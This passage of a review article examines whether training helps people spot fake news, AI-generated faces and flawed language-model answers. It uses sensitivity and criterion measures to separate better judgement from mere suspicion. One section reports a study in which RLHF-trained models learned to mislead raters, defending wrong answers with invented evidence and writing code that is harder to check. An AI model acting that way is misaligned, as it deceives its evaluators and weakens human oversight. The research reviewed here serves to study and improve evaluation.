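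The choice of test items may matter more. A course about manipulative language should help people separate manipulative posts from neutral ones, but a post's tone doesn't reliably show whether it is true. Stafford worries that the false items in these experiments might contain clear but unrealistic signs of being false. Participants could then get better at telling true items from false ones in the experiments without getting much better at judging ordinary news. Irving and Askell warn about the same problem when they discuss "tells" in debate experiments.

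Stafford also points out that all 33 experiments come from one extended research group, so pooling the results would not remove a flaw they share. The same objection applies to the 2023 reanalysis, which used data from that group. Graham and colleagues collected their own data, but from far fewer people and with only one game.

*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pools data from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and reaches nearly the opposite result to Simchon and colleagues: inoculation and media literacy lessons made people stricter without improving their discrimination. The supporters' reply moved Stafford back towards thinking that inoculation works, though with some doubt. That seems reasonable for the training as a whole. For the original *Bad News* game, the evidence still points to a clear rise in suspicion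 when the true items are as obscure as the false ones, and at most a small gain in discrimination.

### Teaching players about true news

Greater suspicion does people reading the news more harm than good. Seabrooke and colleagues note that most people see more true news than false. In *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) found that people already made more mistakes about true news than about false news in 203 of 303 results from 67 papers.

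Seabrooke and colleagues suggest reasons why *Bad News* might not improve players' ability to tell true news from false. The game teaches players a lot about false news but little about recognising true news. The techniques it covers also appear in accurate reporting, since reputable newspapers can cover politics in a polarised way. A player who treats polarising language as a sign of falsehood will therefore reject some true stories.

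The game's developers have tried to correct this by adding feedback. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, had 191 people play *Bad News* and then rate 12 new items, three of them true. A randomly chosen half learned after each rating whether the item was true and which technique, if any, it used. A week later, compared with people who received no feedback, this group's ratings had fallen by a further 0.56 standard deviations for false items and risen by 1.03 for true ones, whereas general suspicion would have lowered the ratings for both.

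Part of that gap may come from a change in how people used the scale. The feedback counted a rating as correct only if it was near the correct end of the scale, so participants may have learned to give more extreme ratings. That would widen the gap between the average ratings of true and false items even if people got no better at telling them apart. Leder and colleagues addressed this in a second experiment and found that simpler feedback also worked.

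The gains were much smaller when the developers built feedback into the public version of *Bad News*. Seabrooke and colleagues list improvements in discrimination of 0.06 standard deviations in two experiments, one not statistically significant, and 0.19 in a third, in which players also became slightly less suspicious. Players were not randomly assigned to receive feedback, so these experiments are weaker evidence than the laboratory studies, but they suggest that a game can teach people about false news without making them distrust everything.

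### Checking whether evaluators have become suspicious

A course for evaluators of AI outputs could go wrong in the same way as *Bad News*. If raters catch more invented references after practising on answers that contain them, they may have learned to recognise invented references, or they may now distrust any answer that cites a source. To find out which, the developer needs to include enough sound answers in the test and report both d′ (how well raters tell flawed answers from sound ones) and c (how inclined they are to call any answer flawed).

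Extra raters cannot make up for a shortage of sound answers. If 100 raters judge the same three sound answers, the developer has 300 judgements, but the result still depends on the peculiarities of those three. A test with dozens of sound answers, about half the total, would be much more reliable and would not itself teach raters to expect flaws.

The sound answers should also be about as hard to judge as the flawed ones. If everyone knows the sound answers are right, the test will miss a rise in suspicion, as may have happened with the news about Brexit. The developer can check the difficulty by having untrained raters score the answers first. If the test uses different answers before and after the course, half the raters should see the two sets in the opposite order.

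## Five minutes of training on AI-generated faces

In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked people to tell photographs of real faces from AI-generated ones, and gave some participants five minutes of training first. The test used equal numbers of real and AI-generated faces, and the paper reported both sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c). Trained participants did better, but for people with ordinary face-recognition ability, training only raised performance from worse than guessing to about as good as guessing.

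### The training and the tests

The 664 participants took the tests online. They included 283 super-recognisers, people who are exceptionally good at remembering and comparing faces. These people had scored at least two standard deviations above average on three or more tests of this ability. The other 381 participants were ordinary volunteers.

Half of the participants judged one face at a time. They saw 80 real faces and 80 fake ones, and had ten seconds to call each "real" or "not real". The other half saw a real face next to a fake one and picked the fake. Being more suspicious of faces in general doesn't help in the two-face task, because participants must choose exactly one face from each pair.

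The fake faces came from StyleGAN3, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of two AI models trained against each other. One generates faces and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones, which pushes the first to generate more realistic faces.

The training covered artefacts, the visible mistakes that a generator leaves in an image. Participants saw six fake faces with a note about what was wrong with each, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd-looking hairline. They then judged ten faces, learning after each one whether they had been right, and looked at the six examples again.

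### Results with one face at a time

The table shows the results of the one-face task. Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces* gives the percentages for real faces.

| Group | Fakes called fake | Real faces called fake | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, untrained | 31% | 46% | −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary, trained | 51% | 49% | −0.07 (probably +0.07) | 0.00 |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 39% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
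| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 37% | 0.74 | −0.02 |

The minus sign in −0.07 is probably a misprint. The trained ordinary group labelled slightly more of the fakes than of the real faces as fake, and the published comparison with the super-recognisers is consistent only with +0.07. Either way, the margin of error is about 0.12, so this group did no better than guessing.

Without training, both groups tended to call faces real, and training removed that tendency. If nothing else had changed, the ordinary participants would have called about 60% of the real faces fake. They called only 49% fake while catching many more fakes, so the training must also have affected how they told the faces apart.

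The two-face task supports this conclusion, though less strongly. Super-recognisers picked the fake 54% of the time without training and 64% with it. For ordinary participants, the figures were 42% and 48%, still no better than guessing. Their d′ rose by 0.23, with a margin of error of about 0.20, so the true gain in this task could be very small.

### What a score below chance means

A d′ of zero amounts to guessing, while a d′ clearly below zero means that people can detect a difference but misread it. A person with a d′ of −0.49 and no bias toward either answer would be right about 40% of the time, or about 60% if they reversed every answer.

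In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) investigated what people misread by showing 124 participants white faces, half real and half from StyleGAN2, an earlier version of the generator. Participants judged 66% of the AI faces to be human, but only 51% of the human ones, which gave a d′ of −0.49. Those who made the most mistakes about AI faces tended to be the most confident.

Another 610 people, who did not know that any of the faces were artificial, rated them on 14 qualities such as symmetry and attractiveness. They rated the AI faces as better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable than the real ones. The first group had treated good proportions and familiarity as signs of a real person, and memorability as a sign of a fake, so they had used three informative cues in the wrong direction. Miller and colleagues then trained a simple computer model on the ratings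 of all 14 qualities. It classified the faces with 94% accuracy, so people could evidently see most of what they needed to tell the faces apart.

This kind of error is easy to miss in an average. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (Nightingale and Farid, 2022), untrained people classified 48% of faces correctly, which looks like guessing. Miller and colleagues split the same data by race and found that people were right about 41% of the time on white faces and 50% on other faces. The fake faces came from StyleGAN2, which was trained mostly on white faces. That may be why its white faces were especially convincing.

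### Removing an error or cancelling it out

The scores of Gray and colleagues' ordinary participants suggest that they lost a systematic error without learning to tell real faces from AI-generated ones. But the training never mentioned proportions or familiarity, so participants may have kept misreading those cues while spotting enough artefacts to compensate. For example, a d′ of about +0.5 on fakes with visible artefacts and −0.5 on the others would give an overall score near zero.

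The super-recognisers' untrained score was already zero, so they had no overall reversal to correct, yet they gained at least as much from training as the ordinary participants. The training therefore probably gave people new information about artefacts, rather than only stopping them from misusing old information.

To check whether training corrected the original error, researchers could score people separately on fakes with and without visible artefacts. If trained people still score below chance on the fakes without artefacts, the error remains, and it will reappear in their overall scores when generators stop making the mistakes that the training covered.

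### Limits of the experiment

Gray and colleagues recruited new people for the training experiments instead of randomly assigning one pool of volunteers to training or no training. The trained and untrained groups may therefore have differed from the start. Among super-recognisers, at least, any such difference probably made the training look less effective, because the trained ones had slightly lower scores on some of the earlier face tests.

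The training also combined labelled examples with feedback, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped. Trained people spent longer on each face. In the one-face task, ordinary participants averaged 3.0 seconds with training and 1.6 without, and slower members of the trained group tended to score higher. Some of the benefit may have come from looking more carefully, and telling people to slow down might have been enough to produce that part.

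Everyone took the test right after the training, so the experiment did not measure how long the effect lasts. Training also did not help with every face. In the one-face task, trained ordinary participants were less accurate than untrained ones on 9 of the 80 fakes, and trained super-recognisers were less accurate than untrained ones on 3. In the two-face task, the figures were 28 and 20 of the 80 pairs, respectively. Only about 60 people per group judged each image, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

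### Other lessons about artefacts

Nightingale and Farid had also taught people about artefacts. Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces* reports that 315 people took the test untrained and 219 others took it after training. The trained group got 59% right, 11 percentage points more than the untrained group. They also received feedback after every face during the test, so they had far more practice than Gray and colleagues' participants.

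Advice without feedback did less in Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022), *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*. They randomly assigned 280 people to one of four groups:

- looking at 20 labelled fakes
- reading about ten telltale features, with examples
- reading the same advice and seeing reminders under every test image
- ranking greeting messages, as a control task

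None of the three kinds of help significantly improved accuracy, which was 62% overall. The study was large enough to detect a moderate benefit but could have missed a small one. Its results suggest that feedback matters, as it seemed to in the debiasing games, but the experiment didn't test this directly because no one in it received feedback.

Participants in Bray and colleagues' study did better than chance even without help, unlike the ordinary volunteers in Gray and colleagues' study. Bray and colleagues used StyleGAN2's output without removing flawed images, whereas Miller and colleagues used faces without obvious flaws. People can look for visible mistakes in unselected fakes, but they have to rely more on the general impressions that mislead them when the fakes are carefully chosen.

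*Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025) found that a lesson on artefacts mainly made people more suspicious. The researchers randomly assigned 184 people to a training session or a coffee break halfway through a test. Afterwards, the trained group recognised 79% of the fakes, up from 57%, but its accuracy on real faces fell from 78% to 63%. The control group's scores hardly changed.

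The trained group's averages correspond to a rise in d′ from about 0.94 to 1.15 and a fall in c from 0.30 to −0.24, so the shift towards suspicion was much larger than the gain in sensitivity. Detection rose from 25% to 63% for GAN faces, but only from 89% to 95% for faces from a diffusion model, a newer type of generator that produces an image by gradually removing noise. After allowing for the extra false alarms, d′ for the diffusion faces stayed at about 2.0. The figures for each type of face are rough because each half of the test contained only four fakes of each type.

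### Teaching people to read the cues correctly

If people misread cues they can already see, trainers could teach them what those cues mean. Seabrooke, Pattni and Higham (2024), in *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces*, tested a course called DISCERN-AI that does this. The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes a three-part session of 15 to 20 minutes. Trainees first learn that well-proportioned, familiar faces are more likely to be artificial and memorable ones more likely to be real. They then learn to use signs that people overlook, such as a highly polished image, and to ignore useless ones, such as smooth skin.

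In four experiments with 661 people, those without the training scored below chance at telling AI-generated faces from real ones, and those with it scored above chance. Trained people identified more of the fakes and mistook fewer real faces for fakes, so they had not just become more suspicious. People who took a shortened version of the training still scored above chance 20 days later.

Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, also taught people about overall appearance, but did not tell them how to use it. Participants saw faces labelled as human or AI and rated each on distinctiveness, memorability, proportion, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*. This took about half an hour, according to The Martlet's *New study contributed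 to by UVic Different Minds Lab successfully trains humans*.

All 45 participants improved on faces they had not seen before, and their average accuracy nearly doubled. A separate group who took the test twice without training showed that practice did not explain the gain. Accuracy can nearly double only if it starts at about chance or below, so people may have improved largely by reversing cues they had been misreading.

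These two courses had better results than most of the lessons on artefacts. They also show that correcting a bias can raise people's accuracy above chance. When people misread an informative cue, learning its true meaning makes them more accurate, even if they see nothing new in the faces.

### Why lessons about artefacts expire

Teaching people to spot a generator's mistakes is unreliable because developers try to remove them. Training a GAN also reduces these mistakes, since one of its two models learns to avoid flaws that the other can detect. People who use fake faces for fraud can discard any image with an obvious flaw.

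Gray and colleagues describe two earlier studies that show how much such training depends on visible flaws. Both used morphed photographs, which blend different people's faces. Training helped when the images still had blurred hair and jawlines. It had no effect when other researchers removed those flaws and taught people to look for subtler signs, such as smooth skin.

*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested lessons on faces from newer generators. The researchers first examined 100 images from each of five generators. Malformed teeth appeared in 20–50% of StyleGAN3's images, but in none from Stable Diffusion 3.5 (a diffusion model released in 2024) or GPT-5 (released by OpenAI in 2025). More than half of the images from these two models looked too perfect, while none of the GAN images did.

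The researchers then randomly assigned 524 people to one of the five generators and to one of two lessons. The general lesson covered artefacts from all five generators, and the specific lesson covered only artefacts from the generator used in the person's test. Both included practice questions with explanations. The table shows accuracy on single faces before and after each lesson.

| Generator | General lesson | Specific lesson |
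|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 57% to 68% | 58% to 68% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65% to 72% | 65% to 79% |
| GRAM-HD (another GAN) | 73% to 77% | 70% to 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88% to 81% | 89% to 97% |
| GPT-5 | 75% to 76% | 82% to 94% |

The general lesson did not help with the two newest generators and may have done harm. People who took it rejected more real photographs in both cases, probably because they were looking for faults that these generators don't produce. The specific lesson did not significantly reduce accuracy on real faces.

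Each test contained only ten single faces, and the second test used different images from the first, so some of the changes may be due to easier or harder images. The study also had no untrained group. The comparison between the two lessons is more reliable because everyone assigned to a generator saw the same images.

The newer fakes were easier to detect than the old ones, so a cue people were taught can stop working even if the task gets no harder. They then need to look for a different cue. But newer images are not always easier to detect. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* that people could not tell generated images from photographs even when they knew the face.

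Forgetting seems to be a smaller problem than outdated content. Guo and colleagues retested 342 of their participants five months later and found no significant decline in accuracy. The retest reused some images from the earlier test, but accuracy on new images was similar. People can evidently still remember a lesson after it has become outdated. Miller and colleagues warn that training could then make overconfidence worse. Someone who has learned to look for bad teeth may take good teeth as proof that a face is real.

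Lessons about overall appearance might last longer. Generators learn patterns that many faces share, so the faces they produce tend towards the average, according to Scientific American. Dawel and colleagues expect this tendency to outlast particular artefacts. But their study and the DISCERN-AI study both trained and tested people only on StyleGAN faces, so neither shows that the lessons work on other generators. Guo and colleagues found that newer images look idealised, which is encouraging, although an idealised look is not the same as average features.

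Developers who teach evaluators to spot a model's typical mistakes will have the same problem when they release the next model. They would need to test the training again on both sound and flawed answers from the new model.

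## Training people who judge language-model answers

The faces in those experiments were either real or artificial, but a language model's answer can be wrong in many ways, and a rater may have to look something up to tell whether it is. Researchers have measured several systematic errors that people make when judging such answers, but have studied much less whether training corrects them.

### Factual errors in a confident tone

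Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. To some requests they added a hidden instruction to sound authoritative and persuasive, and to others a hidden instruction to sound cautious and unsure. Crowd workers then marked the texts that contained factual errors. The researchers checked 300 of the texts more carefully themselves to estimate how many actually contained errors. The table leaves out texts in which the model refused the request.

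| Tone | Marked as wrong by crowd workers | Marked as wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if the workers were right every time they marked an error, they caught only about one in eleven of the faulty assertive texts, compared with more than half of the faulty cautious ones. The researchers checked only about 60 texts in each tone, so the difference between their figures for cautious and assertive texts could be due to chance. But the gap of 22 percentage points between the researchers' and workers' figures for assertive texts is too large to be due to chance.

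The workers missed these errors although they had written instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They were also instructed to judge each kind of error separately, so that a correct but irrelevant answer would still pass on accuracy. To see whether workers were paying attention, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer to a different request. Workers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked more of them as factually wrong, although the mismatch had not changed the facts. This is the same halo effect that managers showed when they rated their staff, and it persisted despite the instruction to judge errors separately. Every worker received that instruction, so the effect might have been larger without it.

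### Length and agreement

Hosking and colleagues also found that quality scores rose with answer length until the answers became repetitive. This is weaker evidence of bias than the result on tone, because a longer answer may contain more useful information.

Raters may also favour answers that agree with them, which would help explain why Shapira and colleagues found reward models that scored agreeing with a user's mistake higher than correcting it. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* reports an experiment on a related tendency. People answered a question and then received advice from an AI, which was correct only when their first answer was wrong. Some people had a neutral adviser, while others had one that was warm, acknowledged their point of view and affirmed them.

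The warm adviser talked people out of correct answers 32.3% of the time, compared with 24.2% for the neutral one. For wrong answers, the rates were 39.4% and 26.3%. People followed the warm adviser more whether or not it was right, so looking only at the corrected mistakes would have suggested that warmth improved their judgement. The experiment changed several features of the adviser at once, so it cannot show how much affirmation contributed.

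### Models trained on their raters' approval

Training that relies on raters' verdicts can also make a model harder to judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared raters' verdicts on two small models before and after this training (RLHF). One model answered questions about long passages, and the other wrote programs.

Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers. They saw the passage, two possible answers, and the model's argument for the one it chose, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups practised on warm-up examples first and earned more for correct verdicts.

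RLHF barely improved the models' correctness, but it raised raters' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points. When the question-answering model's reward imitated human verdicts on similar answers, raters' approval of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. When the reward came from votes on Chatbot Arena, it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Approval of wrong programs rose by 18.3 points. With the first kind of reward, the share of all raters' verdicts that were wrong rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

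After RLHF, the question-answering model defended wrong answers with consistent but false arguments that used invented or selective evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. It was rewarded for any program that passed the two simplest tests available, which helps explain this. The researchers chose that reward to imitate human approval, because they had noticed that raters wrote only two or three simple tests per program.

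A course based on the original model's mistakes would have prepared raters for errors that the trained model made less often. Lessons on AI-generated faces similarly become outdated as developers improve the generator, but here the raters' own approval reinforces the mistakes they miss. An hour of practice in writing harder tests might have helped the students more than a warning about persuasive answers.

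Developers have since replaced the models in both of these studies, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest. But recent experiments show that people still readily accept wrong answers. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes one in which people could consult Step 3.5 Flash, a model that usually got the questions wrong. People without AI answered 27% of the questions correctly and admitted that they did not know 44% of the time. With the model, these figures fell to 9% and 3%. Paying people for good answers raised the figures only to 16% and 8%. In another 2026 study, by researchers at Wharton, people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time.

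These people were using AI to answer questions, and an evaluator whose job is to find mistakes may be more alert. The first experiment also deliberately used a model that was usually wrong, so its figures show how badly people can be misled, not how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Twenty minutes to check each answer

Wen and colleagues' readers had only three minutes per question and could not look anything up. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave people far more time. They recruited 106 UK freelancers, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and experts had confirmed which one was correct.

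For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read a long answer from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and revised their estimate. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using a chatbot, and revised their estimate again. The researchers had told participants that the model was usually but not always right. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

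The model also gave a randomly chosen half of the participants six questions to research that might help them check its answer. This guidance gave no overall advantage. Participants who received it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about 2 percentage points, so any benefit was probably very small. Someone who accepted every answer from the model without research would have scored 75%.

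People's estimates moved towards the model's answer during their research whether it was right or wrong, but they moved less when it was wrong, so the research had some value. Even so, people in both groups were more confident in the model's wrong answers after 20 minutes of checking than before. Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the model and had taken this as a sign that it was right.

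Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias. It could also reflect a lack of knowledge. A person with no legal or medical background may be unable to find the error in 20 minutes, and someone who searches for an error and finds none has some reason to become more confident. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because everyone saw the model's answer before starting the research. A comparison group that did the research before seeing the answer could separate them. The difference matters for training because a course on confirmation bias would not supply missing legal or medical knowledge.

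The guidance may even have done slight harm. People with guidance moved less towards the model's answer when it was right than people without guidance, and just as much when it was wrong. This harm appeared only in the first of two waves of participants, so it could be due to chance. Experts reviewed the suggested questions for the twelve wrong answers and thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

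### Arguments for both sides

The same team had tried a different kind of help in a preliminary experiment. Each of 192 people answered four questions, one from each of the same subjects, while chatting with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Half of them first read two arguments by the model, one for each possible answer.

The model alone got 75% of the questions right. People who chatted with it but saw no arguments got 69%, significantly worse than the model. People who saw arguments for both sides got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. Seeing the arguments also did not significantly increase how much people's accuracy improved during the task.

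An extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), separately examines the questions the model answered incorrectly. Each of the 192 participants had one such question, and 72 got it right. Those who had read both arguments did so more often, and they were no less accurate on questions the model answered correctly. Showing people opposing arguments may therefore be a promising way to make them more selective about when to trust the model. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison, and participants who read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall.

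All the participants also received tips on questioning a model, such as asking for specific facts before asking for its answer. In 40 of the 72 successful cases, people drew contradictory statements out of the model or pieced together the right answer from several replies. In another 20, the model supported the right answer during the chat. Because everyone received the tips, the experiment does not show whether they helped. Even if they did, they might not work on a model that gives wrong answers consistently.

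The tips came from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its conversations about factual questions and found that people sent fewer messages in successful ones, an average of 4.5 compared with 5.6 in unsuccessful ones. They suggest that people did well by giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they did not. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. If the suggestion is right, this strategy offers little protection against a model's errors on questions that no rater can answer.

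Neither of the team's experiments tested bias training. Participants had the suggested questions and opposing arguments as aids while they judged, but received no training in recognising or resisting confirmation bias.

### Three short lessons on machine-written text

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tested whether instruction helped evaluators distinguish human-written stories, news articles and recipes from ones written by GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Untrained crowd workers were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. They called about two-thirds of the texts human, and their comments suggested that many of them underestimated what a machine could write.

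The researchers then gave new workers one of three short lessons:

- written instructions, which told them to look for repetition and factual mistakes and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style
- three practice texts, each followed by the correct answer and an explanation
- three practice pairs, in which they had to pick the machine's text from two with the same opening, followed by the same explanations

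Each lesson had 390 participants, who then judged five texts each. The table shows sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c), calculated from the published averages with machine-written text as the signal to detect.

| Lesson | Machine texts called machine-written | Human texts called machine-written | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 35% | 0.02 | 0.37 | 50% |
| Instructions | 39% | 35% | 0.11 | 0.32 | 52% |
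| Practice texts | 50% | 39% | 0.27 | 0.14 | 55% |
| Practice pairs | 50% | 45% | 0.13 | 0.06 | 53% |

Only the practice texts significantly improved accuracy, and their effect was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. With a d′ of 0.27, even the best possible criterion would give only 55% accuracy, so these workers were already as accurate as their sensitivity allowed.

People also accepted genuine human writing as human less often after a lesson. The rate was 65% without a lesson, 61% after the practice texts and 55% after the practice pairs. The pairs mainly made people more willing to call a text machine-written, as *Bad News* made players more willing to call a headline false. The practice texts did more to help people tell human writing from machine writing. After the practice texts, half of the reasons people gave were about content, compared with a quarter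 before, and fewer were about grammar or style.

The untrained workers came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign workers to training or no training. The task also differs from most evaluation work, since a text can be obviously machine-written and still be a good answer.

### Reminders for people who label text

Before raters began comparing chatbots' answers, researchers tried brief reminders on crowd workers who labelled text to train simpler models. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2019), in *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, asked workers whether statements on controversial topics were neutral or opinionated. Workers with strong opinions gave biased labels, even when they were very experienced. Measures that included making workers aware of this problem could reduce the bias. Researchers can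 measure such a bias as the gap between a worker's verdicts on the two sides of a topic, which would remain if the worker merely became more suspicious of every statement.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) gave raters information about each text instead of warning them about themselves. Raters who were told that a tweet was probably in African American English were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The information may have corrected a mistake, because words that sound rude in one dialect can be ordinary in another. But there is no independent record of which tweets were truly offensive, so we cannot tell whether the raters also missed more real abuse. In signal detection terms, the raters' criterion changed for these tweets, but we don't know whether their sensitivity did.

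### Lessons on relying less on chatbots

More recent trials have tested ways to stop people from accepting a chatbot's wrong answers. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian secondary-school students to one of two texts. The longer one, which students spent about four minutes on, explained how ChatGPT works, showed examples of its mistakes and gave advice on using it. The other was a short general introduction.

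The students then solved eight mathematical puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT they could accept or reject. Half the recommendations were wrong. Students who had read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong ones, compared with 56% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 37% of the correct ones, compared with 19% in the control group, a statistically significant difference.

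These averages correspond to a fall in c from about 0.51 to 0.15, so the lesson made students more willing to reject any recommendation. Their d′ was also lower, at about 0.37 compared with 0.73 in the control group. The sample was too small to show that the lesson made students worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones. It was also too small to rule out a useful effect on how they judged wrong recommendations, since the margin of error on that difference is about 20 percentage points. Puppart and Aru contrast their result with that of Morrill and Noetel (2023), who found that a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake.

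In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a longer lesson with more practice. French pupils aged 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. In small groups, they predicted whether a request would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and improved the request. Two days later, they solved six science problems using a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested request, and half of these requests left out information the chatbot needed. The table compares the results with those of Puppart and Aru.

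| Study | What people could accept | Flawed ones accepted, untrained and trained | Sound ones accepted, untrained and trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | ChatGPT's solutions | 56% and 49% | 81% and 63% |
| Clerc and colleagues | Suggested requests | 67% and 52% | 79% and 74% |

Trained pupils also accepted sound requests less often, but this drop was much smaller than the drop for flawed requests and was not statistically significant. When trained pupils accepted a flawed request, they were about twice as likely to ask a follow-up question. Their final answers averaged 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3 for the control group.

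It is less clear whether the workshop improved pupils' ability to tell good requests from bad ones. Pupils who attended had a d′ of 0.53, compared with 0.28 in the control group, but the difference was not significant. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly taught pupils to act on problems they noticed. The same lesson might help evaluators who suspect an error but approve the answer anyway.

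Pupils attended the workshop by class rather than by random assignment, and 27 attendees missed the test, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even so, the comparison with the four-minute text is consistent with the debiasing experiments, where practice usually worked better than explanation alone.

Bad advice can also mislead professionals who have been trained. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, whose suggestions contained deliberate errors for one of the two groups. Physicians who received the flawed suggestions reasoned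 significantly less well than those who received sound ones. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it could not show whether the course had reduced automation bias.

People can also feel better informed after a lesson without judging any better. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a trial on AI literacy and persuasion, people who acted out the stages of training a language model then rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group did. Such self-ratings are weak evidence of better judgement. In Clerc and colleagues' study, what pupils said about their own understanding did not predict how they used the chatbot or how well they did.

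### Warnings about errors

Warning people takes less time than teaching them, but experiments on warnings have had conflicting results. *Interacting with fallible AI* describes a study in which people classified images alone and then again with advice from a simulated AI, which became less reliable partway through. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive either instructions that encouraged distrust or neutral information. According to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, an account from TRR 318, the German research centre behind the study, the instructions encouraging distrust did not improve performance and tended to make it worse.

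*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports a more favourable result from three experiments with imitation medical images. People who had worked with a biased AI could carry its bias into later decisions they made alone, and a message about the risk of AI errors reduced this effect. Such a message can work by making people check the AI's advice or by making them ignore it, but people who ignore it also lose the advice that is correct.

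Reminding people to think during the task may be more selective. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* reports an experiment in which students who had to reflect while using ChatGPT accepted 39.7% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 62.4% for students who used it freely. Both groups still often followed correct recommendations. But the reflection step, like Recchia and colleagues' opposing arguments, was part of the task, so the result does not show that students would keep reflecting without it.

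### What developers publish about their raters

Developers have published more about how they choose raters than about how well they train them. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that OpenAI selected raters who often agreed with one another, and that these raters agreed 76% of the time. Anthropic chose people who wrote well, hoping they would also have good judgement, and its raters agreed 63% of the time. Other researchers used a smaller group of raters whose verdicts closely matched those of experts.

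The choice of raters can change the data considerably. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets of ratings and found that inconsistent raters' answers leaned in a particular direction and were not just random noise. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, though this does not show that the remaining raters were right.

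Some developers have also published the instructions they give raters. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, by Hosking and two colleagues, prints its instructions in full, and two of the three worked at Cohere, a company that builds language models. Hosking and colleagues suggest that more precise instructions, several examples and better-trained raters could reduce the halo effect they found, but they did not test this.

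One study had one group of raters check each answer for a list of errors before giving it an overall score, while another group gave only an overall score. The first group's scores depended more on the listed errors. A developer can therefore change how much raters care about accuracy by changing what the raters do first. Using the checklist first does not help raters find errors they would otherwise miss, and the group that used it included the workers who overlooked most of the mistakes in assertive texts.

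Developers can also try to improve ratings through supervision and pay. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes ways to monitor raters and reward careful work, and reports that more than 20% of the labels in many preference datasets are unreliable. It also notes that preference data usually lack correct answers to check raters against. Pay can make people try harder, but paying raters more for correct verdicts did not prevent the errors in Wen and colleagues' study. In Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment, telling people about a possible £6 bonus did not significantly change their accuracy.

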